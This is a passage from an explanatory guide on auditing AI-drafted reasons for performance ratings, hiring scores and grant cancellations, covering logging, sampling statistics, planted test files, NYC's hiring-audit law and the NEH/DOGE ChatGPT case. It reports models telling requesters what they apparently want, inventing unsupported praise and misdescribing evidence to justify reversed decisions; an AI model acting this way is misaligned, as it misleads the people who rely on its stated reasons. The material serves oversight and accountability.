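The form should keep asking reviewers to explain rejections, because reviewers have biases too, their overrides can be worse than the original evaluation, and their explanations can reveal faults in the tool. It should also ask reviewers to explain acceptances. In both cases, the reviewer enters the passage that decided the matter and the strongest passage on the other side.

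Requiring a passage makes it harder to fill the box with "agree with recommendation". The system also shouldn't fill in the box for reviewers who accept, because accepting would then take one click again.

### Which cases deserve the time

Suppose a full review takes an hour, most of it spent reading the record. A company with 200 employees would need 200 hours, which it may not have.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) sets the level of human control by two factors: how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences are. It rates bank lending high on both, so a loan officer makes the final decision, can allow for circumstances such as a recent change of job, and can pause the system if it shows systematic bias. By the same reasoning, Dana's review needs a full check if the AI proposed the rating and the rating affects her pay. It needs much less checking if her manager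 chose the rating from the record and used the AI to correct the grammar.

Those two factors leave out how close the decision was. Dana's borderline case deserves more time than the case of a colleague who got a 3 on every model run. A thin record or an objection from the employee is also a reason for a full review.

Suppose 40 of the 200 employees meet one of these conditions. Reviewing them in full, along with a random 10% of the other 160, would take 56 hours. If eight of those 160 reviews had a serious fault, there would be a 42% chance that the sample of 16 included none of them. A sample can reveal a common fault in the system, but it doesn't help the employees left out of it, so they need a way to request a full review.

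Reviewers should not know in advance which files are in the sample, and they should first rate those files from the record, as in a full review.

In investment work, an analyst might use AI to pick 20 companies to study from a list of 300. She will examine those 20 closely anyway, so she will probably notice any mistakes among them. Nobody will look again at the other 280, so most of the rationales she samples for checking should come from that group. If the AI recommends putting a large share of a fund into one company, such as Norvale, she should always review the recommendation in full.

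## Auditing a system in use

A manager checking Dana's review can open her file and ask colleagues what happened. An auditor may have 5,000 reviews to judge, months after they were finished. She can check only a sample, and only if the system kept the records she needs.

### What the system has to log

| Item in the log | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The record as the model saw it | Whether the model received the finance email, or the software cut it to make the file fit |
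| The full prompt | Whether the manager called Dana "a star" before asking for a review |
| The model's version and settings | Whether two reviews came from the same system |
| The evidence notes | Whether someone gathered the evidence before the rating or to fit it |
| The first rating, from the model and from the manager | Whether either one changed after the manager saw the draft |
| Every edit and its author | Who removed the late handover guide |
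| The time of the rating and the time of the reasons | Whether the reasons could have influenced the rating |

The log should include discarded drafts. Dana's file received a 4 in 8 of 20 runs, so a manager who requests up to five drafts has a 92% chance of getting at least one 4. If the system saves only the draft she keeps, nobody can tell that she requested others.

The record should also separate judgements from exceptions. Suppose a director raises Dana's rating from 3 to 4 because a competitor has offered her a job. Company policy may allow that, but the review should not then claim that her work met the standard for a 4. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) makes the same point about hiring. Waiving a requirement and finding that a candidate meets it can lead to the same decision, so a reviewer can't tell which happened if the record merges them. The paper recommends storing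 the evidence, assessment, any authorised exception and decision separately, but does not test whether this helps reviewers catch mistakes.

These logs contain sensitive details about employees, so few people should have access to them. The law may determine how long the company keeps them.

### How many cases to check

Before drawing a sample, the auditor decides what counts as a failure. This might be any claim that the record contradicts, or any claim that the rating depends on but the record doesn't support. She then draws the cases herself, at random, from the log.

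The formula used earlier for errors in investment memos also gives the sample size. If 5% of rationales fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which first passes 95% at n = 59. For a failure that occurs in 1% of cases, she would need 299. If all 59 cases are clean, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. In a company with 5,000 reviews, that still leaves room for nearly 250 bad ones.

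Estimating the rate takes more cases. Suppose 14 of 200 sampled rationales fail, which is 7%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for low rates, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.07, n is 200 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 4.2% to 11.4%, or between about 210 and 570 of the 5,000 reviews. If she checked 800 cases and found the same rate, the interval would narrow to 5.4% to 9.0%, for four times the work.

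The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 200 reviews come from only ten managers, one manager's habit of praising people in the prompt could cause a dozen of the failures, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The sample should include as many managers as possible.

A simple random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 reviews decide a promotion or are on the border between two ratings. A sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, so the auditor deliberately checks more of these. The results below are invented.

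| | All reviews | Checked | Failed | Reviews that each checked case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes or borderline | 500 | 100 | 12 | 5 |
| Other | 4,500 | 100 | 4 | 45 |

In total, 16 of the 200 checked cases failed, but 8% is the wrong estimate for the company because half the sample came from a tenth of the reviews. She has to weight each failure by the number of reviews it represents:

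(12 × 5 + 4 × 45) ÷ 5,000 = 4.8%

The company-wide estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the 3 points from a simple random sample of 200. But she also learns that the failure rate is probably much higher where a mistake does the most harm.

### Planted test files

People may disagree about what a real employee's review should have said. The auditor can avoid this by inventing employees and writing files for which she knows the right response. She first arranges with HR to remove these files before anyone sets pay, then sends them through the same software and human reviewers as real files.

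| Test file | What a sound system does | Signs of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little evidence:** a job title, a project plan and one thank-you email | Returns "not enough evidence" and lists what is missing | An overall rating, or praise for "a dependable year" |
| **A contradiction:** the project plan names one person as lead and the closing report names another | Quotes both documents and leaves the point open for a person to settle | Credit for leading the project, with no mention of the conflict |
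| **A pair that differs only in a cue:** the same file with last year's rating shown as a 2 or a 5 | Gives both versions the same ratings over repeated runs, and the same reasons | A higher rating for one version, or a missed deadline that is "serious" in one and "minor" in the other |

If the model flags the contradiction but the manager deletes the warning, the company needs to fix the human review, not the model.

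Testing for a cue takes more than one pair of files. Roy and colleagues put 80 names on each résumé and found no significant link between scores and whether a surname belonged to a disadvantaged caste or tribal group in India. Yet one model gave the same weakened résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some gaps were in the opposite direction. An auditor who had tested only that pair might have reported a bias that the full set of names did not support.

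A system that gives everyone a 3 will pass the cue test, so the auditor also needs a pair like the one described earlier, where one file is plainly weaker. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it recommended shortlisting both versions every time. The researchers also asked four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Across all the jobs, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. A missed removal can put a false reason on the form, such as "SQL: present" for someone whose résumé no longer mentions SQL.

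### Patterns across many cases

Some faults are hard to see in a single review. Software can count them across the whole log, and the auditor can then read a sample of the reviews counted for each fault. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Auditors can look for phrases that recur in reviews of different people. If "calm under pressure" appears in 31% of reviews, but only 6% of the files contain an evidence note about how someone handled pressure, the model is probably adding the phrase regardless of the evidence. Repetition alone is not a fault, because "met all agreed deadlines" may be true of half the department.

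**Missing negative evidence.** The auditor counts how many favourable and unfavourable evidence notes reach the final review. If 75% of the favourable notes do but only 25% of the unfavourable ones, she checks at which stage the unfavourable notes were dropped. If they are already missing from the model's drafts, the prompt may need an instruction to include them. If they are in the drafts but not the final versions, managers are removing them. Managers may have good reasons, such as a complaint being trivial, so she has to read what they removed.

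**Ratings that rise after editing.** Suppose managers changed 140 ratings after seeing the model's drafts, raising 126 and lowering 14. The model may have been too harsh, or managers may be avoiding awkward conversations. An auditor can check how many of the 126 increases managers supported with new evidence. She should also check whose ratings rose, because fair drafts can lead to unfair ratings if managers mostly raise them for people they like.

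Reviews of some groups may be vaguer or focus more on personality. One group's reviews might describe finished projects, while another's call people "warm" or "abrasive" without an example. The auditor should compare people in similar jobs with the same rating, since reviews of receptionists will mention manner more often than reviews of accountants.

An auditor also has to look at combinations of groups. Suppose 40% of Black women and white men receive vague reviews, compared with 20% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 30% for women, men, Black employees and white employees, so comparing by sex or race alone doesn't reveal the difference. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that audits of one attribute at a time can miss failures in explanations for particular subgroups. The study it cites tested face-analysis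 software, not hiring, so the warning is supported more by arithmetic like this than by evidence from employment.

### When to correct, suspend and retest

The company should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the auditor found. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate. With 14 failures in 200, the interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the sample is too small to show whether the system is over the limit.

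The company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. If the reviews affect pay, it could require the whole interval to be below 5%, which allows at most three failures in 200. For low-stakes drafts, it might suspend the system only if the whole interval is above 5%, which takes at least 17 failures. With 14 failures, it would suspend the system under the first rule and keep using it under the second.

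Some findings justify suspending the system without any sampling, including missing logs, a rating for an almost empty file, and planted pairs in which ratings repeatedly change with an employee's race or sex. During the suspension, managers can write reviews themselves from the evidence notes.

Even below the limit, the company has to correct each faulty review, reconsider its rating and tell the employee. It should then look for other reviews that the same cause may have affected. If a template that asked for "three standout strengths" led the model to invent one, the company should check every review written from that template.

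The auditor needs to retest whenever the model, the prompt, the form or the rules for using the output change. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the résumés the model would shortlist from those it would reject. The best cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who switched from MiniMax-M3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro but kept the pass mark at 53 would let through many candidates whom the new model would reject if asked directly.

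The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same files. If she used two different samples of 200 files and the failure rate fell from 7% to 4%, the improvement could easily be chance. Suppliers can also update a model without telling customers, so it is worth rerunning some planted files every month. She should keep a few files secret so that nobody can adjust the prompt to pass them.

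### What published audits have missed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion for bias every year. The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or scores them above the median. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which is that group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The law sets no pass mark, requires no action on a bad result, and does not require anyone to read the tool's reasons.

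*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 of these audits, all that could be found by November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

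Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included data on few or none of its own applicants. Some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool, because they had no version numbers.

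Pooling data across positions can hide adverse impact, even when the data are real. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that employers had screened with software from pymetrics, which scores people on online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data to analyze separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The data end in 2022, and about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers said New York's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data this way.

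An audit of written reasons can also miss a problem in one department if it reports only the overall failure rate. A rate of 7% across ten departments of equal size could be 5% in nine of them and 25% in the other.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's reviewers had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but they did not consult the office when deciding on possible violations.

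Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and public posting. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. The Comptroller reviewed enforcement, so the findings don't show whether the tools were biased.

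National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the city had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. An employer should likewise be cautious about taking a lack of appeals as proof that its reviews are sound. The auditor can submit a test appeal and see who answers it.

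The auditor should also return to check whether the company has acted on her findings. In a separate review, the Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

Roy and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions and justifications stayed consistent with the résumé when someone without authority tried to influence the result. In 2,191 comparisons, the attempt reversed the decision 93 times, and each time the justification had a new fault. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met", although the résumé had not changed. Among the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same, eight justifications had a new fault, which an auditor who checked only decisions would have missed.

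The 93 out of 93 result is less surprising than it looks, because a model can hardly justify the opposite decision from the same evidence without misdescribing that evidence or contradicting itself, unless it admits that someone asked for the change. Roy and colleagues say that decisions and justifications "often" diverge, but new faults appeared in under 5% of these comparisons. They used synthetic résumés and checked whether the reasons matched the evidence. They did not check whether the reasons had produced the decision, which would take something like a deletion test.

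### The auditor's independence

An internal auditor knows the company and can usually get the logs quickly, but she should not have built the system or report to the person who bought it. An outside auditor may hold back criticism to keep the client. Either one needs to choose the sample and the planted files herself and be free to report whatever she finds.

The pymetrics case shows why the terms of access matter. The company funded an outside audit, published in 2021. The researchers inspected seven of its models, found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact, and concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limitations. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in a substantial minority of positions.

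Both findings can be true, because a check on seven models in training doesn't show what happened when models were used for more than a thousand positions. There is also no evidence that the funding influenced the earlier result. But Bommasani and colleagues had data on real applicants, and their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

An auditor of performance reviews should ask for similar terms in writing. If HR instead gives her 40 files it chose, she should say so at the top of her report and not use them to calculate a company-wide failure rate.

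## Legal duties and internal rules on giving reasons

The most detailed public account of how AI-written reasons have been used comes from a lawsuit over US humanities grants. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut federal spending, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), together worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Her 143-page opinion quotes the prompt, the spreadsheets, the emails and the testimony of the people involved.

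### ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling grants

NEH staff had already rated recent grants for their connection with DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and other subjects targeted by Trump's executive orders. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those staff had marked "N/A". He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications.

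ChatGPT answered yes for all three of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics, "#DEI" |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion | It would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |

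Each reason describes its project fairly accurately, so checking each claim against the project description would find little wrong. But the description doesn't justify the answer "yes". In the museum's case, ChatGPT may have picked up the word "inclusive" from the description. The other two reasons contain no recognisable link to DEI.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets that had a column headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the spreadsheets to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of it. McDonald replied that a project should keep its funding if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this. Their cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and about 40 survived.

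The grantees got different reasons. One version of the cancellation letter cites the agency's changed priorities, the president's agenda and a failure to comply with the terms of the grant, but does not mention DEI. Nobody had made findings about individual grantees' compliance. DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. A scholar who proved that she had followed every term of her grant would have been rebutting a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

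### What the court decided

McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints and perceived ties to the Biden administration. She also held that it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to choose grants. She further held that DOGE had no legal authority to choose them.

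None of these holdings depends on how bad ChatGPT's reasons were. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label alone marked a grant for termination. Using a system that identified DEI projects perfectly would have raised the same constitutional problems. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions, where poor reasoning would have mattered more. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that AI-written reasons are unlawful.

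Its clearest lesson for other organisations is that they remain responsible for the AI answers they adopt. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one that he had reviewed, disagreed with and set aside.

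Fox also defended some of the answers under oath. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying, "It's focused on a singular race." If that was why he cancelled the grant, the written reason was faithful, and it helped show that the decision was unconstitutional.

McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted from his repeated requests and supplied reasons to satisfy him. This fits the research on models that agree with their users, but nobody in the case tested it. The words "at all" could have produced many of the same answers, since almost any history project relates to somebody's culture. The opinion doesn't report how often ChatGPT answered no, and its examples include some of the strangest answers. Rerunning the same descriptions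 with a neutral question and a definition of DEI would show how much the wording mattered.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is still considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, on its case page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In a related case, the Supreme Court declined on 16 November 2026 to review an order that blocks some other grant terminations, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). That refusal does not settle who was right, and a different appeals court has lifted an order against the same two executive orders. Legal 500 advises grantees to keep every letter and policy document showing why an agency ended their grant, because the agency's reason can affect which court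 hears the claim.

### Reasons written after the decision

When the lawsuit began, the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. They contained nothing about how the grants were selected and did not mention ChatGPT. The court ordered a fuller search, and the government produced about 3,700 more. In her order, McMahon relied on the basic rule of US administrative law that an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave when it made the decision.

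The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. In the 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, saying that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1943 and refused to consider better arguments that the commission offered only in court. The commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result for reasons of its own, and won in 1947.

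An agency can therefore keep its conclusion if it makes a new decision with new reasons, but it can't attach those reasons to the old decision. The same distinction is useful in performance reviews. If Dana shows that her handover guide was on time, her manager can reopen the rating, look at the record again and explain a new decision under the current date. The manager should not ask a model to find another reason for the old rating.

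A reason can also be false when it is first given. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had already wanted the question, and that his staff had then looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. An AI system makes it much quicker to find a reason for a decision that has already been made.

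Most private employers in the US don't have to give a reason for a rating or a dismissal. But if an employee sues for discrimination, the employer normally has to give a lawful reason, and the employee can try to show that it is a pretext. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may conclude that the real one was discrimination, though it doesn't have to.

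Courts often treat a change of reasons as evidence of pretext, and a company that uses AI can change its reasons without meaning to. Suppose Dana's review attributes her rating of 3 to the late handover guide. She complains, and HR asks a model to summarise the decision. The summary emphasises a lack of leadership. Months later, someone asks the model to draft a letter to Dana's lawyer, and the letter emphasises the errors after the launch. The company has now given three reasons for one rating, although nobody has lied. HR should therefore quote the original reasons instead of generating them again. Adding detail to a consistent reason is much less risky than changing it.

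Evidence found after a decision can't have influenced it. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old employee, who sued for age discrimination. The newspaper then discovered that she had copied confidential documents and argued that it would have dismissed her for that anyway. The Supreme Court ruled that this evidence could limit what she recovered but did not defeat her claim, because the newspaper could not have acted on something it did not know.

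Some laws require employers to give the true reason for a dismissal. In Missouri, many employees dismissed by a company can request a letter "truly stating" why. In Great Britain, an employment tribunal can award two weeks' pay to an eligible employee whose employer gave inadequate or untrue written reasons.

### Which laws require a true reason

Some laws on automated decisions require the actual reason, others an understandable explanation, and others only a reasonable basis for the decision.

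| Rule | When it applies | What the explanation must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone | Clear and meaningful |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | A significant decision is solely automated | True and understandable |
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | True and specific |
| California privacy regulations | Software makes a significant decision without real human involvement | A clear account of the system's logic and how the business used its output |
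| US rules for brokers | A broker recommends an investment | Usually no written reason, but the recommendation needs a reasonable basis |

The EU AI Act treats systems that evaluate workers' performance, or help decide on promotions and dismissals, as high-risk. A tool that only improves the wording of a finished review may be exempt, unless it profiles the employee. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and override it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

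These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law called the Omnibus, which took effect in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and consumer credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal postponed only the chapter containing the duties above, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Employers should therefore take legal advice before assuming that the right to an explanation also starts in December 2027.

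A clear explanation can still be false. "The system drafted your review and your manager confirmed the rating, mainly because of the late handover guide" is easy to understand, but Dana can't tell from it whether the guide affected the rating.

**EU data protection law.** The GDPR has stricter requirements for the accuracy of explanations but covers fewer decisions. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

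A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a deletion test or a reversal. A company that has run such tests on the rating can tell the person something true about it, but one that has only asked the model to explain it may not be able to. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

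A decision can still fall under these rules when a human signs it. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Dana can also request her personal data, however the decision was made. This data generally includes opinions about her, since the court ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. Her employer may have to remove information about colleagues such as Omar.

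**US credit law.** Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

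Companies are covered too, although larger ones may have to request the reasons in writing. Suppose a US lender refused Ostrey Freight's loan because of the default estimate tested earlier. The covenant changed that estimate, so the lender could list it as a principal reason. Customer concentration didn't change the estimate, so listing it would probably be inaccurate. The founder's university also changed the estimate, and the lender would have to disclose it if it was among the principal reasons. Lenders therefore have good reason to find such influences before making a decision.

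**California and Colorado.** California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover employment, pay, credit and several other areas. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people in advance and, on request, explain the system's logic and how they used its output. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision.

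The regulations apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who rates Dana from the record meets that standard, but one who clicks "accept" probably doesn't. California's September 2026 law on AI-only firing also concerns whether a person decides. Even when a person does decide, the reasons she gives may be untrue, particularly if a model wrote them.

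As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required businesses to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, then took up a narrower replacement with a proposed start in January 2027. Employers in Colorado will need to know which text applies before they design their forms.

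**Investment advice.** The rules for recommending shares barely address how a recommendation is reached. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest. The older suitability rule, which still covers many other customers, requires a reasonable basis to believe the investment suits them. A broker with sound reasons for buying Norvale could meet either standard even if an old "buy" heading had produced the recommendation. The SEC encourages brokers to record the basis for complex recommendations but does not require a record for each one. In the EU, an adviser must give retail clients a statement of how the advice fits their goals and circumstances.

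Under the SEC's Regulation AC, an analyst who publishes research must certify that the report accurately reflects her own views about the shares. She can use AI to draft a report on Norvale, but if she has no view of her own and adopts the model's "buy", it is hard to see how she can sign the certification. Brokers' research reports must also disclose what percentage of the firm's ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell", which helps a reader judge how much a "buy" means.

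Regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to generative AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told firms in a 2024 notice that its rules apply whatever technology they use. Its 2026 oversight report creates no new legal duties but describes useful practices, including saving prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people check the results. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

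### Rules for an organisation to adopt

Few of these laws would give Dana the real reason for her 3 if her manager had a genuine part in the decision. Her employer can fill that gap with its own rules, for example:

Under these internal rules, one named person is responsible for each rating, can change it, and can explain it without reading from the draft. Each review states whether AI corrected the wording, drafted the reasons or proposed the rating. Nobody asks AI to justify a rating before recording the evidence for it. Employees can see the criteria and the evidence notes, and can correct both the notes and the review. Appeals go to someone who has not read the rationale and has the authority to change the rating.

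Putting a name on a document is not enough to satisfy the first rule. McDonald's name was on every cancellation letter, but DOGE had overruled him, and under questioning he could not explain why some grants had not been cancelled. Similarly, if a director changed a manager's rating, the director owns it. A company can test ownership by asking the manager why Dana got a 3 and a colleague with a similar record got a 4.

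A general notice that "we may use AI in our processes" would not satisfy the second rule. Dana's review might instead include the sentence "An AI system drafted the reasons from evidence notes; her manager chose the rating before seeing the draft." A similar line on the spreadsheet would have given McDonald good reason to question the rationales sooner. A manager may worry that disclosure will make employees trust a review less, but they should trust it less if nobody has checked the draft.

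The third rule still lets a manager get help with writing. She may well have formed a view of Dana over a year of working together. She first records that view and the passages behind it, then asks the model for a draft based on them. If the passages don't support the rating, the model should report that instead of looking for other support. A prompt such as "Give me reasons why Dana is a 3" breaks the rule if the manager has recorded nothing, and so does generating drafts until one sounds right.

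Employees can't correct evidence they haven't seen. In Houston, a school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district later settled. The teachers had constitutional protections as public employees. Dana works at a private company and probably lacks those protections, but she has the same practical problem. If a colleague gave feedback in confidence, her employer can show her a summary that describes the event without naming the colleague.

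For an appeal, the reviewer needs the record, the criteria and any corrections from Dana. The reviewer rates the case from these before reading the original rationale, because people tend to defer to AI advice they have already seen. The original rating is hard to hide because Dana's complaint will probably mention it, but HR can pass on her factual corrections first and hold back the rest of the complaint until the reviewer has rated the case. In a small company, the only person who doesn't know the rating may also know nothing about Dana's job, in which case expertise matters more than a blind review.

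NEH grantees had nothing like this. The letter they received said that exceptional circumstances made the normal notification process impossible, and it gave an email address for "only urgent questions".

### Whether the rules only produce paperwork

Sceptics can reasonably object that managers will fill in the new fields the way they filled in the old ones, but with AI. The grants case supports this objection. DOGE's spreadsheets had a field for the reason, and ChatGPT could fill it for any grant, so requiring a written reason for every cancellation would have changed nothing.

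Requiring written reasons used to have the useful side effect of slowing people down. Fox's spreadsheet had about 1,160 rows of descriptions for ChatGPT. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed more than 190 hours to write the explanations, and might have stopped to reconsider the entry on the whaling museum. When a model writes the reasons, that delay disappears, so a duty to give reasons is less effective by itself than it once was. Duties that AI can't easily perform for the manager, such as explaining a rating in person, therefore matter more.

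Research on accountability suggests that timing also matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. People thought more self-critically if they knew this before forming an opinion and did not know the other person's views. If they had already committed themselves, they tended to defend their position. Many of the experiments took place in laboratories, and all predate current AI systems. The findings still support rules that apply before the rating, such as recording the evidence first, over a form to complete afterwards.

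Paperwork can also be valuable even if it doesn't improve the decision. The grantees won partly because DOGE's prompt, spreadsheets and emails had survived. From the government's first 27 documents alone, the court could not have learned how anyone chose which grants to cancel. But the help came slowly. McMahon noted that the cancellations were still in effect more than a year later, whereas a scholar who had taken unpaid leave to write a book needed someone to stop them in April 2025.

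New York City's hiring law, discussed earlier, shows the risk of requiring employers to publish audits that nobody checks properly. An employer that adopts the five rules should therefore measure whether the rules change anything. It can count the drafts that managers reject, the ratings that change after an evidence check, and the appeals that succeed. If 500 reviews produce none of these, the drafts may be excellent, or managers may be approving whatever they receive. Sending the same managers a few test files with obvious errors would help distinguish between these explanations.

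The employer can also drop a rule if its burden outweighs its benefit. If a manager uses AI only to fix the grammar of a review that has no effect on pay, one line of disclosure is probably enough. A rating that could lead to someone losing their job justifies all five rules, even though they take up an hour of a second manager's time.
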